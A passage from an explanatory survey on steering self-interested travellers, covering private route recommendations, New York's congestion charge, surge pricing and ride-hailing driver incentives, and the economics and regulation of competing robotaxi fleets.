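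The planner could instead send each driver a private recommendation. On accident days, the planner tells everyone to take the one-hour road. On clear days, the planner recommends that road to a random half of the drivers and the variable road to the rest.

| What drivers learn | Clear day (hours) | Accident day (hours) | Average (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nothing | 0.81 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
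| Private recommendations | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.875 |

Following the advice is in each driver's own interest. A driver sent to the variable road knows it is clear. A driver sent to the one-hour road knows the probability of an accident is 2/3, so the variable road would take 70 minutes on average (1/3·0.5 + 2/3·1.5 hours). The random draw also gives every driver the same chance of the quick road.

Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, prove that a planner using this kind of fair private message can do just as well by sending only route recommendations that drivers want to follow. They also derive exact conditions for reaching the system optimum on a broad class of networks with linear travel times. These conditions would fail if the accident added only one hour, because a driver sent to the one-hour road would expect the other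 road to take 50 minutes and would ignore the advice.

The scheme also depends on what drivers believe about the roads. In the example with the longer delay, anyone who thinks accidents happen on fewer than a third of days would ignore advice to take the one-hour road. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) studies how much performance a planner must give up so that drivers with slightly different beliefs all want to comply. The best achievable result gets worse as this requirement gets stricter.

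### Will drivers trust the advice?

Over time, drivers can learn that the planner is steering them. On a third of the days when the app in the example recommends the one-hour road, a neighbour who got the other advice arrives in half the time. Following the advice was still faster on average, but it may not feel that way. When the recommended road is slower on average, suspicion is justified. *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (Brown, Nadendla and Das, 2025) attributes drivers' lack of trust to the difference between their motives and the planner's, and proposes a system that estimates each driver's trust and adapts its advice. The system reduced congestion and travel times, but only in simulation.

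Zhu and Savla (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, tested whether people trust route advice. Each of 33 students chose among three routes for 100 rounds, with advice that was, on average, in their interest to follow. They also saw a rating of the advice based on earlier participants' reviews. By the end, the rating was close to its maximum and participants almost always followed the advice.

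This evidence is encouraging but weak. The experimenters told participants to follow the advice more often when the rating was higher, and paid them more for making the same choices as earlier participants. All the other drivers were simulated. The experiment also did not test advice that would slow a driver down to benefit others.

Google has run a much larger test on real roads, a six-month experiment in ten US cities described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). In each city, the researchers chose about 100 congested road segments. On some days, Google Maps steered drivers away from these segments if another route took about as long, and on other days it worked normally. This changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and by 0.35% on all affected roads, including those that received the diverted traffic.

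Switching the whole city back and forth was a good design because it captured effects on drivers who did not use the app. The gains were small, but the intervention was also small. Since the alternative routes took a similar time, the experiment shows that a navigation service can spread traffic while barely delaying its users, but not that users would accept much longer trips.

### New York's congestion charge

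New York introduced the first charge of this kind in the United States in January 2025. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Drivers pay $9 a day to take a car into Manhattan south of 60th Street between 5am and 9pm on weekdays or 9am and 9pm at weekends, and 75% less at other times. The charge is higher for trucks. The fee is $0.75 per taxi trip and $1.50 per ride-hailing trip. Two highways along the edges of the zone are exempt.

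This charge is very different from a marginal-cost toll, because most roads in the region remain free and a driver pays the same for driving one block or all day. Economists could not predict whether the charge would push traffic onto roads outside the zone or reduce it there too.

Cook and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, measured speeds with Google Maps data and used other large US cities to estimate what would have happened without the charge. They found that the charge raised average speeds in the zone by 11%. The effect was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, which is consistent with some drivers coming back once they noticed the roads were faster.

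Official figures are harder to interpret. According to SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), fewer vehicles were entering the zone after twenty months than in the first year. The city's yellow-taxi indicator showed lower speeds, while the state's before-and-after comparison showed higher ones. Neither measure contradicts the Google Maps estimate, because traffic can be slower than it used to be and still faster than it would have been without the charge.

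The feared displacement of traffic did not occur. Speeds rose by 6.4% on the roads most used by traffic to and from the zone, and by 1% to 1.5% even on highways and main roads with little such traffic. Warren (2026), in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*, reports that the city's Health Department found no increase in pollution near major highways outside the zone, although opponents had expected dirtier air in places like the neighbourhoods along the Cross Bronx Expressway.

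The charge did not noticeably improve air quality either. Spangler (2026) reports in *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality* that almost none of the changes the department measured were statistically significant. Cook and colleagues likewise found no detectable effect on fine particles in the zone, on spending in shops and restaurants, or on the number of pedestrians.

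Supporters also credit the charge with faster ambulances, but accounts differ on how much time it saves. King (2026), in *NYC Congestion Pricing Cut EMS Response Times By Over A Minute*, reports that response times fell by more than a minute and passenger vehicle traffic fell by 21%. Kessler (2026), in *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap*, a newsletter from a group that favours the charge, says emergency vehicles save up to a minute.

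Most of the benefit to drivers went to people who did not pay. Trips into the zone became 3.7% faster and trips out of it 6.2% faster. Someone who used to drive an hour each way now pays $9 to save less than six minutes a day, which is worthwhile only if they value an hour at more than about $95. Trips entirely outside the zone sped up by just 0.4% to 1.9%, but they are so numerous that they account for most of the total gain. As on Pigou's roads, time savings alone do not compensate most of those who pay, and the revenue goes to the city's transit system instead of back to drivers.

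## Ride-hailing drivers: where they wait, which trips they accept and how they are paid

A ride-hailing platform, like a city that sets a toll, has to influence drivers it cannot command. Platforms such as Uber and Lyft set the rider's fare and the driver's pay, and offer each request to a driver, usually the nearest. Drivers decide when to work, where to wait and which trips to accept. Each driver's earnings depend on where the other drivers are and which trips they accept. When requests exceed the available cars, the platform temporarily raises prices (surge pricing). The owner of a driverless fleet avoids part of the problem of influencing drivers by deciding where every car goes.

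### What a trip is worth

The pay for a trip is only part of its value to a driver, because the trip also determines where and when the driver is next free. Let V(a, t) be what a driver at place a and time t can expect to earn, after costs, during the rest of a shift. A trip to place b that takes d minutes is then worth

pay − cost + V(b, t + d)

Suppose one trip pays $20 after costs and ends downtown, where the driver can expect to earn another $60 before going home. A second trip pays $25 after costs but ends in a quiet suburb, where the driver can expect to earn only $45 more. The downtown trip is worth $80 in total and the suburban one $70, so the driver prefers the downtown trip even though it pays less.

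*Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ma, Fang and Parkes, 2018) describes how drivers exploit differences in pay between places and times. Drivers just outside a surge zone decline trips and drive into it, sometimes with the app off, and drivers near a stadium wait for the game to end. Where the app hides destinations, experienced drivers phone the rider to ask, and cancel if the answer is a quiet suburb. Penalties for cancelling don't solve the problem because drivers can go offline instead.

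Refusing a trip can even help the group. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a driver is near the stadium ten minutes before the Super Bowl ends, and the platform sets prices from current demand alone. If the amounts are in dollars, a driver who accepts the trip on offer earns at most $5 after costs over the next half hour, while one who waits for the crowd earns $25 and serves a rider who values the trip far more.

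### The wild goose chase

A shortage of idle cars can waste the time of a whole fleet. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, start from the fact that every working driver is idle, on the way to a pickup or carrying a passenger. If L drivers complete Q trips a minute, pickups take T minutes and rides take t minutes, then

L = I + T·Q + t·Q, so Q = (L − I) / (t + T)

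where I is the number of idle cars. Pickups take longer when there are fewer idle cars, because the nearest one is farther away. If cars could drive in straight lines across an open area, pickup time would be proportional to 1/√I. Suppose there are 100 drivers, rides take 15 minutes and pickups take 20/√I minutes:

| Idle cars | Cars on the way to a pickup | Cars with a passenger | Pickup time (minutes) | Trips per hour |
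|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5 | 31 | 2.5 | 123 |
| 25 | 16 | 59 | 4 | 237 |
| 12 | 24 | 64 | 5.8 | 254 |
| 4 | 38 | 58 | 10 | 230 |
| 1 | 57 | 42 | 20 | 170 |

With fewer than 12 idle cars, the fleet completes fewer trips although more drivers are busy. This is the wild goose chase, and it feeds on itself:

1. At a busy hour, new requests use up most of the idle cars.
2. The nearest idle car is now farther from the next rider, so pickups take longer.
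3. Cars on long pickups cannot take new requests, which leaves even fewer idle.
4. The fleet completes fewer trips and drivers earn less. Some go home, and the shortage gets worse.

The slide stops once long waits make enough riders give up. The fleet in the table could end up with one idle car and 20-minute pickups, completing 170 trips an hour when the same drivers could complete 254. Taxis hailed on the street avoid this problem because they pick up passengers where they find them.

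A higher fare ends the chase by reducing requests. Suppose the platform raises the fare until only 237 people an hour want a ride with a four-minute wait. Then 25 cars stay idle, and the fleet completes 67 more trips an hour than at the lower fare. Drivers earn more per trip and complete more trips, so more of them may work. The main losers are riders who would rather have waited 20 minutes for a cheap ride.

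Always sending the nearest car also leaves the idle cars badly spread out. *The Increasing Gap Dynamics in a General Spatial Matching Model* (Fielbaum, Cominetti and Correa, 2026) shows this on a circular road. Suppose four idle cars stand 1 km apart on a 4 km loop, so a new rider is on average 250 metres from the nearest. When one car leaves, a 2 km gap opens. Half of all new riders then appear in that gap, on average 500 metres from a car, and whichever car picks them up leaves a wider gap behind. Cars that finish trips reappear at random places, which does not fill the gaps fast enough, so the idle cars end up more unevenly spread than if they were placed at random. Choosing the best car for each rider, with future riders in mind, does not remove the problem. In simulations with Manhattan trip data, these gaps led to "wild goose chases", in which cars drive long distances to pick up riders.

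Castillo and colleagues, one of whom worked at Uber, looked for chases in the company's Manhattan data from December 2016 to February 2017. In their model, a chase begins when the ratio of idle cars to cars on the way to a pickup falls below a threshold between 1/4 and 1/2. (The ratio in the table is 12 to 24, or 1/2.) The ratio was below 1/2 in 11.4% of observations and below 1/4 in 1.36%, so chases were uncommon while surge pricing was in use. Pickup times and rider cancellations began to rise sharply as the ratio fell towards 1/2.

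The researchers then fitted their model to the Manhattan data to compare prices. Fares 30% below the best level reduced the total benefit to riders, drivers and the platform by 41%, whereas fares 30% above it reduced it by less than 4%. A platform that had to charge the same fare at all hours would therefore choose a high one, at the 92nd percentile of the fares it would charge with surge pricing. Compared with that single fare, surge pricing in this model mostly makes quiet hours cheaper. The exact figures depend on assumptions about how riders respond to prices and waits.

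A platform could instead refuse to send cars beyond a certain distance, but riders would then wait without knowing when a car would come. *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2025), the published version of the study, finds that some changes to the matching rule also prevent chases, but that surge pricing works better. Riders as a group seem to benefit from surge pricing. The survey *ride hailing and urban transportation* reports a 2025 estimate by Castillo that it raises rider surplus, the value of rides beyond what riders pay for them, by 3.57% of gross revenue.

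### Why multiplying pay leads drivers to refuse trips

A surge can bring in more drivers and still give them a reason to refuse some riders. Platforms traditionally multiplied the normal rate, for example by two, for the whole of any trip that began during the surge. Suppose the normal rate is $0.50 a minute and a surge that doubles it will end in ten minutes. A driver can take a 10-minute trip now, or refuse it and hope for a 40-minute trip in five minutes' time. After the surge, the driver can always find work at the normal rate. Earnings over the next 45 minutes would be:

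| | Accept the short trip | Refuse it and get the long trip |
|---|---|---|
| Surge doubles the rate | $27.50 | $40.00 |
| Surge adds $12.50 to any trip | $35.00 | $32.50 |

With the multiplier, a driver on the long trip keeps earning double for 35 minutes after the surge ends. A driver who refuses a short trip earns only $17.50 if no long trip comes, so refusing is worthwhile when the chance of getting a long trip is above 44%. With the fixed bonus, the driver never gains by refusing. The two schemes cost the platform the same if it pays for one trip of each length.

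*Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2021) proves a general version of this result. Its model switches at random between normal and surge periods, and drivers know each trip's length before they accept it. When surge pricing multiplies the normal fare, a driver can gain by refusing short trips during a surge and long trips outside one. A long trip at the normal rate may make the driver miss the next surge. If conditions never changed, paying the same rate per minute for every trip would give drivers no reason to refuse any.

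The researchers then derive pay that makes every trip worth accepting. For a trip of length τ it has the form

w(τ) = m·τ + z·q(τ)

where m and z are constants that differ between normal and surge periods, and q(τ) is the probability that the market will be in the other state when the trip ends. If the current state ends at rate s and the other state ends at rate r, then

q(τ) = s/(s + r) · (1 − e^(−(s + r)·τ))

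Suppose surges last 15 minutes on average and normal periods last an hour, so that s = 4 and r = 1 per hour during a surge. Then q is 0.45 for a 10-minute trip and 0.77 for a 40-minute trip. The extra pay z·q(τ) is only 1.7 times as large for a trip four times as long, so a fixed bonus is a good approximation.

This works for all trips if the ratio of normal to surge hourly earnings is above a threshold C. For one of the paper's examples, with the same surge pattern, 12 requests an hour and trips averaging 20 minutes, the formula gives C ≈ 0.66. Earnings of $40 an hour in normal periods and $60 in surges would be just above this threshold. If surges pay much more than $60 in this example, the platform can still make every surge trip worth accepting, but drivers may refuse long trips in normal periods. C is lower when trips are short, because a short trip is less likely to make a driver miss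 a surge.

A simple fixed bonus does not always make drivers willing to accept every surge trip, but in the researchers' calculations it did so under more of the conditions common in practice than the multiplier did. For example, when surge earnings were twice normal earnings and drivers received 30 requests an hour during a surge, drivers had no reason to refuse any surge trip with the bonus, but had reason to refuse some with the multiplier. The multiplier works better when surges last a long time, because conditions then change little during a trip. If the bonus is too large, drivers may refuse longer trips and look for several short ones.

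Garg and Nazerzadeh compared the schemes using 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers for RideAustin, a non-profit service in Texas, in early 2017. For each trip, they found another driver who was free nearby and compared the two drivers' earnings over the next 90 minutes. Under RideAustin's multiplier, long trips became more valuable as the surge grew, but short ones did not, and drivers would often have earned more by refusing them. When the researchers recalculated pay with a bonus of the same total cost, short trips during high surges became worth about $15 an hour more. They assumed that drivers would have accepted the same trips under either scheme, so this does not measure how many refusals the bonus would prevent. Uber has moved from multipliers towards bonuses, and this research informed the change.

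### A price for every place and time

Garg and Nazerzadeh's model leaves out geography. Ma and colleagues' Spatio-Temporal Pricing mechanism sets a separate price for every combination of origin, destination and departure time. Its inputs are each rider's trip and willingness to pay, when and where each driver becomes available, and all travel times and driving costs.

The platform first builds a network with a point for each place at each time, such as "the stadium at 10pm". A link connects two points if a car can get from one to the other, with or without a passenger. Waiting is a link from a place to the same place a little later. A plan is a flow of drivers through this network. The cost of a link is the driver's cost minus the value of the trip to any rider in the car, so the flow with the lowest total cost is the plan with the greatest total benefit. Computers can solve minimum-cost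 flow problems efficiently, and there is always a best solution that assigns each driver to a single path.

The prices come from the same calculation. Let Φ(a, t) be how much the total benefit would rise if one more driver were at place a at time t. The price of a trip that costs the driver c and takes d minutes to reach b is

p = Φ(a, t) − Φ(b, t + d) + c

Riders thus pay more for trips that start where cars are needed and less for trips that end there. In a simulated morning rush hour, trips from downtown to the residential area were almost free because cars had to return there anyway to collect more commuters.

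When a driver makes several trips, the Φ at the end of one trip cancels the Φ at the start of the next. Total earnings after costs therefore equal Φ at the driver's starting point. Two drivers who start at the same place and time earn the same, even if one gets a longer trip.

In the Super Bowl example, all three drivers wait at the stadium or go there before the game ends, and each earns $50. A short trip away from the stadium after the game costs $75, compared with at least $100 when the platform ignores future demand. The total benefit is $215, compared with at most $25. (The paper prints 205, but the values and costs it lists add up to 215.)

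If one driver ignores the instruction to go to the stadium, the platform recalculates the prices. Another driver at the stadium would now add $70. Another driver at the destination when the trip ends could only stop work early, which costs $5, so Φ there is −5. With a driving cost of $10, the new price is 70 + 5 + 10 = $85. The two drivers who followed instructions each earn $10 more than planned, and the driver who ignored them loses $20 instead of earning $50.

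A driver who accepts a dispatch earns what one more driver would add at the current place and time. A driver who refuses and goes elsewhere earns what one more driver would add there after the move, when the driver's own arrival has already reduced the need for cars. Ma and colleagues prove that the second amount is never larger than the first. Accepting every dispatch is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that whatever has happened so far, no driver gains by refusing if the others accept from then on.

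Following the plan is not a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other drivers do. Ma and colleagues prove that no mechanism can make it one while also maximising total benefit, balancing its budget, charging riders no more than they are willing to pay, and treating drivers and riders in the same position equally. Suppose one rider at B would pay up to $8, and two riders at A would each pay at least $5. With two drivers, the best plan sends one to each place. If the driver meant for A goes to B instead, the two drivers there share at most $8, or $4 each. The driver meant for B would then earn more at A, where the price must be at least $5, because at a lower price the rider left without a car would envy the other.

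The mechanism's biggest weakness is that it assumes complete information, meaning that the platform and drivers know all demand in the planning period. It also assumes that drivers stay until the period ends and don't care where they finish. Riders can sometimes gain by misstating what a trip is worth to them.

*Dynamic Pricing Provides Robust Equilibria in Stochastic Ride-Sharing Networks* (Cashore, Frazier and Tardos, 2022) models uncertain demand. The platform knows the probabilities of events such as bad weather, and recalculates prices in each period based on drivers' actual locations. In a large enough market, drivers have almost nothing to gain by deviating, and every approximate equilibrium is close to the best outcome. If the platform does not adjust prices to drivers' actual locations, a good equilibrium still exists, but there can also be equilibria with extremely low total benefit.

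Ma and colleagues simulated the end of a sports event, a morning rush hour and trips to and from an airport, with 1,000 random cases for each level of demand. Their mechanism produced a greater total benefit than a simpler rule that sets prices from current demand alone. The advantage grew as the crowd leaving the event got larger and as airport traffic became more one-sided. Before the event ended, the simpler rule sent all 15 drivers at the venue away, and on average only five others arrived in time for the crowd. When most riders were heading to the airport, it sent too many drivers there, and they queued for the few trips back. The simpler rule is a weak baseline because it does not look ahead at all, so the results do not show how much a real platform would gain.

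### How drivers and riders respond to surges

Ma and colleagues cite a study of Uber trips in several US cities in 2014 and 2015, in which drivers supplied more rides when surge prices were high. They also cite a study of New Year's Eve 2014 in New York, when Uber's surge pricing stopped working. Riders waited much longer, and Uber completed a much smaller share of requests. This fits the wild goose chase theory, but one unusual night is not enough to estimate the effect on an ordinary evening.

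Surges also change where drivers wait. Cashore and colleagues cite research with Uber data showing that drivers move towards areas with higher surge prices. Drivers do this partly for the higher pay, but they also learn from a surge that demand in an area is unexpectedly high, and over time they learn which areas tend to be busy.

Drivers who know where to wait and which trips to refuse earn more. According to Ma and colleagues, a 2018 study of more than a million drivers found a 7% gender gap in hourly earnings. The study attributed the gap to differences in driving speed, when and where people drove, and experience, including skill at cancelling trips strategically. Refusals can shift income between drivers, because the trips that experienced drivers turn down go to someone else.

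Drivers could also manipulate prices as a group. If many at an airport logged off together, the platform would have too few cars there and raise the price, and the drivers could then log back on for the better-paid trips. *On Rider Strategic Behavior in Ride-Sharing Platforms* (Mulay, Sen and Ziani, 2024) cites two 2022 studies of how coalitions of drivers can manipulate a platform. The equilibrium result for Spatio-Temporal Pricing does not rule this out, because it covers only drivers who deviate one at a time.

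Riders also respond strategically, and some wait for the price to fall. Mulay and colleagues cite a 2022 model with such riders, in which drivers respond to a surge more slowly than riders do. Waiting helps a platform that is short of cars because it delays some requests until more drivers have arrived.

Mulay and colleagues model how some riders walk out of the surge zone to find a cheaper ride. Suppose 1,000 people are waiting outside a stadium, and in every five-minute period 60 more riders and 100 free drivers appear. The queue shrinks by 40 each period, so it takes 25 periods to clear. If half the crowd walks at once to a neighbouring area with the same flow of riders and drivers and no queue, both areas clear in 13 periods. People already in the neighbouring area face longer waits and higher prices than usual. In the simulations, walking spread demand more evenly and narrowed the price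 difference between the two areas.

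## Robotaxi companies that share streets and customers

A robotaxi cannot refuse a trip as a human driver can, so its company does not need a payment rule that makes every trip worth accepting. The company can also keep cars in reserve for an expected crowd, or move them to a district that is short of cars.

The agents with conflicting interests are now organisations. Companies choose fares, fleet sizes and where idle cars wait, transit agencies choose how often trains run, and cities set the rules. A company may leave a district unserved for the same reason a driver refuses a trip to a quiet suburb. It also has little reason to consider the delay its cars cause others, or the longer waits that result when several fleets split a city's riders.

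### What splitting the riders costs

If idle cars are scattered at random with a density of ρ per square kilometre, the nearest one is on average 1/(2√ρ) kilometres away in a straight line. With four idle cars per square kilometre, that is 250 metres. If two companies each own half the cars and a rider can call cars from only one company, the average distance is 354 metres, or 41% more.

A company can shorten pickups by keeping more cars idle, but this is expensive. With 25 cars idle, the 100-car fleet in the earlier wild goose chase example could reach riders in four minutes and complete 237 trips an hour. If two companies split those riders evenly, each needs 25 idle cars to reach them as quickly, because each has to cover the whole city. Together they need 125 cars. With only 50 cars each, they could complete at most 229 trips an hour in total, and pickups would take more than seven minutes.

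Kondor, Bojic and colleagues (2022), in *The cost of non-coordination in urban on-demand mobility*, estimated this cost from taxi records. In their model, a company that serves T trips a day needs A·T + B cars, where A·T is the number of busy cars and B is the standby fleet. If m companies share the same trips, each needs its own standby fleet, so the total is A·T + m·B. Compared with a single company's fleet, each additional company adds a share

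D = B / (A·T + B)

however the riders divide. In the 100-car example, D is 25%.

The researchers replayed real taxi trips, always sent the nearest idle car, and searched for the smallest fleet that reached 95% of riders within five minutes:

| City | Extra vehicles for each additional company |
|---|---|
| Manhattan | 2.5% |
| Singapore | 8.5% |
| San Francisco | 37% |
| Curitiba, Brazil | 67% |

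Splitting riders among companies requires fewer extra cars where demand is dense and traffic is fast. Smaller companies need proportionally more extra cars. In Singapore, companies with 50%, 35% and 15% of the riders would need 8%, 16% and 48% more cars, respectively, than their share of a single fleet, and the total number of cars would rise by 17%.

The higher figures are probably overestimates, because the records outside Manhattan cover only one taxi operator and real demand was denser. If San Francisco had twice as many trips and needed the same standby fleet, the formula would give 23% instead of 37%. Better forecasts would also lower the figures. In most of the cities, they were much lower for companies that knew every trip in advance, but no company can predict that well, and a small one has fewer trips to learn from.

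### Empty cars passing each other

Splitting demand between companies can also create empty trips. Suppose 100 people an hour ride from downtown to the airport and 100 ride back. A single company can fill its cars in both directions. If riders choose between two companies at random, one company might carry 54 people out and 47 back, and the other 46 out and 53 back. The first company must then drive seven cars back from the airport empty, and the second must send seven empty cars there.

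On average, the split causes about 11 empty trips an hour. With a hundred times as many riders, it causes about 113 an hour, which is a much smaller share of all trips.

The result is different if only 50 people ride back. A single company would then have to return 50 empty cars. Each of the two companies would almost certainly have spare cars at the airport, and together they would also return 50 empty cars, so the split would add no empty trips.

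In *The Price of Fragmentation in Mobility-on-Demand Services*, Séjourné, Samaranayake and Banerjee (2017) consider any network where each company's expected market share is the same everywhere. They prove that as demand grows, the extra empty driving caused by splitting customers between companies either vanishes or grows with the square root of demand. The second case arises when a city has clusters, such as a centre and a distant airport, with balanced traffic between them. New York taxi records from 2016 contain both cases, even in consecutive hours of the same day.

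There is much more extra driving when companies are popular in different places. If everyone rode to the airport with one company and home with the other, each company would make 100 empty trips an hour. In the study's simulations, uneven market shares made the extra driving 10 to 100 times larger once demand had grown.

### Riders with two apps

For a rider who checks both apps and takes the nearest car, the average distance to that car is again 250 metres. If everyone did this, the two companies in the 100-car example would together need no more cars than a single company would. In practice, checking takes effort, and a rider may prefer a cheaper car that is farther away.

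Kondor and colleagues assumed that each rider uses one app, but they cite two theoretical studies of riders who use several. In a 2019 model by Bryan and Gans, drivers spent less time idle when riders used several apps than under a monopoly. Tadepalli and Gupta found in 2020 that using several apps was better for society than using one, but only if the platforms were alike.

Human drivers can also offset the effects of the split by working for several companies at once, as many in the United States do with Uber and Lyft. Séjourné and colleagues argue that chance imbalances grow more slowly than demand, so a constant fraction of such drivers could absorb them. A robotaxi that serves only its owner's app cannot do this. Séjourné and colleagues suggest that cities might require platforms with driverless fleets to keep a significant number of drivers who work for several companies. Kondor and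 colleagues propose a shared pool, in which the city or another body collects all ride requests and the companies compete for each one.

These estimates of extra cars and empty trips leave out the main benefit of competition, which is that it can lower fares. In *Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing* (2026), two simulated companies learned at the same time how to set fares and position idle cars, using data from several cities. They charged less than a monopoly, and both learned effective policies although neither could fully observe the other's. Lower fares are not guaranteed, because pricing programs can also learn to keep prices high together. If a second company does lower fares, that seems worth having 2.5% more vehicles in Manhattan, but the decision is harder in a city like Curitiba.

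### Standoffs in Austin

Robotaxi fleets that compete for riders in the same city also have to share its roads. According to 快科技, Austin is the only city where Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all run robotaxi services. Waymo has about 250 cars there, Zoox arrived in March 2026, and Tesla opened its Cybercab service to the public in September.

The three-way standoff described earlier became public in late October. Herger's blog post about the incident, *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026), mentions previous standoffs between two robotaxis. Its plausible explanation is that companies trained their cars to handle erratic human drivers, but other robotaxis are erratic in different ways.

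That incident looks like a coordination failure. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a car had broken down, and the street would probably have cleared if the cars had followed an agreed order for passing.

In a second incident, in early November, a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*). A rule about who goes first would not have prevented the wrong turn, though it might have helped the cars get out. Two of the three cars had the same owner, so a single fleet can contribute to a blockage without any disagreement between companies.

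The remedy for a blocked street depends on the cause. A robotaxi can block a street even with no others nearby if it misreads a lane, which calls for better software, or runs out of charge, which calls for a tow truck. A right-of-way rule helps only when the cars can move but it is unclear which should go first.

快科技 reports that the companies' cars cannot communicate or coordinate with one another, whereas human drivers settle such encounters with eye contact and gestures. The article names no source, so it is weak evidence that no protocol exists. The cars could follow a shared rule without a radio link. For example, all the companies could program the car nearest a wide spot to back into it. Each company can impose such a rule on its own cars, but a rule for all of them requires an agreement or a regulator. The need for one will grow quickly as fleets expand, because doubling every fleet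 in a city roughly quadruples chance meetings between robotaxis.

### When the city moves first

*Game Theory to Study Interactions between Mobility Stakeholders* (Zardini, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2021) models a city and its mobility companies as players in a game. The city first sets policies such as taxes, transit fares or the number of vehicle licences. The companies then choose their fares and fleets simultaneously, and travellers respond.

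In the simplest version, each company runs on its own road, and a trip takes α + βx minutes when it carries a share x of travellers. Transit costs g and takes ℓ minutes, a minute is worth V to travellers, and a trip costs the company c, including the vehicle. Travellers switch until both options cost them the same:

p + V(α + βx) = g + Vℓ

The company's profit is (p − c)x, which is highest at the fare

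p = (g + V(ℓ − α) + c) / 2

(The paper prints a minus sign before c, but its own profit formula gives a plus.)

Suppose transit costs $2 and takes 40 minutes, while a robotaxi takes 20 + 20x minutes, where x is the share of travellers who use robotaxis. Travellers value a minute at $0.50, and each robotaxi trip costs the company $4. The company charges $8 and carries 40% of travellers. If the city makes transit free, the company cuts its fare to $7 and carries 30%, so the city can lower robotaxi fares without regulating them. This version assumes that some travellers always use transit, so each company competes with transit but not directly with the other companies.

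### Penalties for high fares and poor service

A city can also fine a company, but small fines may change little. Popa (2026), in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*, reports that Waymo's cars had accumulated $9,325 in parking fines and 64 tow-away violations, and kept parking in the zones. The fines come to about $37 for each of the company's roughly 250 cars in the city.

In *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties*, Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) simulated penalties that rise with the size of the violation. One company runs 850 robotaxis in 12 districts of southern Manhattan, with demand based on taxi records from 3pm to 9pm on a day in September 2013. Every three minutes, it sets fares of up to twice the historical level and decides where to send idle cars. Travellers choose between a robotaxi and transit by the logit rule,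 and those who choose a robotaxi switch to transit if they wait more than six minutes. The company learns by trial and error to maximise its profit after penalties.

The first penalty applies to every trip offered at more than 120% of the historical fare. The company pays φ times the excess, so at φ = $10 an offer at 150% costs it $3, even if the traveller declines. The results for the six hours were:

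| φ | Travellers offered a fare above 120% | Average fare (% of historical) | Company's profit | Riders who gave up waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 109% | $129,500 | 309 |
| $1 | 17% | 106% | $128,700 | 379 |
| $5 | 6% | 102% | $127,000 | 601 |
| $10 | 1% | 102% | $126,500 | 667 |

With the $10 penalty, travellers as a group gained the equivalent of $6,700, more than twice what the company lost. Some travellers were worse off in the evening peak, when 97% of the cars were busy and lower fares attracted more riders than the company could serve.

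Part of the response to the penalties was probably due to a flaw in training. At the two lower penalties, a company trained without penalties earned slightly more when charged them than a company trained with them. The company trained with penalties had become too cautious, perhaps because it paid large penalties while experimenting early on. At $10, training with the penalty did raise profit, so that result is more reliable.

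The second penalty applies when robotaxis carry fewer than 60% of a district's travellers. At a penalty level of $200, a company that carries 45% pays 0.15 × $200 = $30 for those three minutes. The share counts all travellers, including those who choose transit, because the company could otherwise meet the target by pricing people out.

The researchers tested this penalty at a fixed level and at levels set by a second learning program, the regulator. Once an hour, the regulator receives the share of travellers served in each district and sets a penalty level from $0 to $200 for each district. Its score falls as shortfalls and penalty levels rise, so it is rewarded for finding the lowest penalties that work. If the score counted penalties paid instead of penalty levels, a very high penalty would not lower it as long as the company complied.

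Without penalties, an average of 26% of districts were below the target. Adaptive penalties averaging $22 reduced this to 19%, and the regulator's score was 15.6% better than with a fixed penalty of $22. When penalties averaged $47, the advantage was 10.5%. These comparisons may favour the adaptive version, because the researchers selected its trained programs by the regulator's score and the fixed-penalty programs by the company's profit.

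Harsher penalties achieved little more. An adaptive penalty averaging $177 left 16% of districts below the target, the same share as a fixed $200 penalty, and reduced the company's profit by about $12,000. Most of the remaining shortfall came in the evening, when nearly every car was in use. The regulator learned to set its lowest penalties then, because the company could do little to improve service. With 1,250 cars and an average penalty of $22, the share of districts below the target fell to 9%.

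A simple fixed penalty therefore seems enough to keep fares down, but no penalty can guarantee service when there are too few cars. The simulation had only one company, and competition from a rival might limit fares without any penalty.

### Paying operators to choose the city's plan

A city that regulates several operators has to predict how they will respond to one another, and the resulting game may have more than one equilibrium. In *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems*, Li, Zhang and Zardini (2026) start from the outcome the city wants and calculate the smallest payment that would make each operator's part in it a dominant strategy. The method, k-implementation, comes from Monderer and Tennenholtz (2003).

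Suppose a robotaxi company and a transit agency would earn the following amounts, in thousands of dollars a day, with the company's listed first:

| | Frequent trains | Fewer trains |
|---|---|---|
| **Low robotaxi fares** | 50, 20 | 65, 25 |
| **High robotaxi fares** | 60, 22 | 90, 30 |

The city wants low robotaxi fares and frequent trains. If trains are frequent, the robotaxi company would earn 10 more by charging high fares. If fares are low, the transit agency would earn 5 more by running fewer trains. The city therefore promises the company 10 and the agency 5 if both follow the plan.

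The city also promises the company slightly more than 25 for keeping fares low if the agency cuts trains, and the agency slightly more than 8 for keeping trains frequent if the company raises fares. Neither operator can then gain by departing from the plan, whatever the other does. When both follow it, the city pays only 15, because it owes the larger payments only if one operator departs from the plan.

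In general, the cost of a target plan z is

k(z) = sum over operators i of [the most i could earn if the others follow z − what i earns under z]

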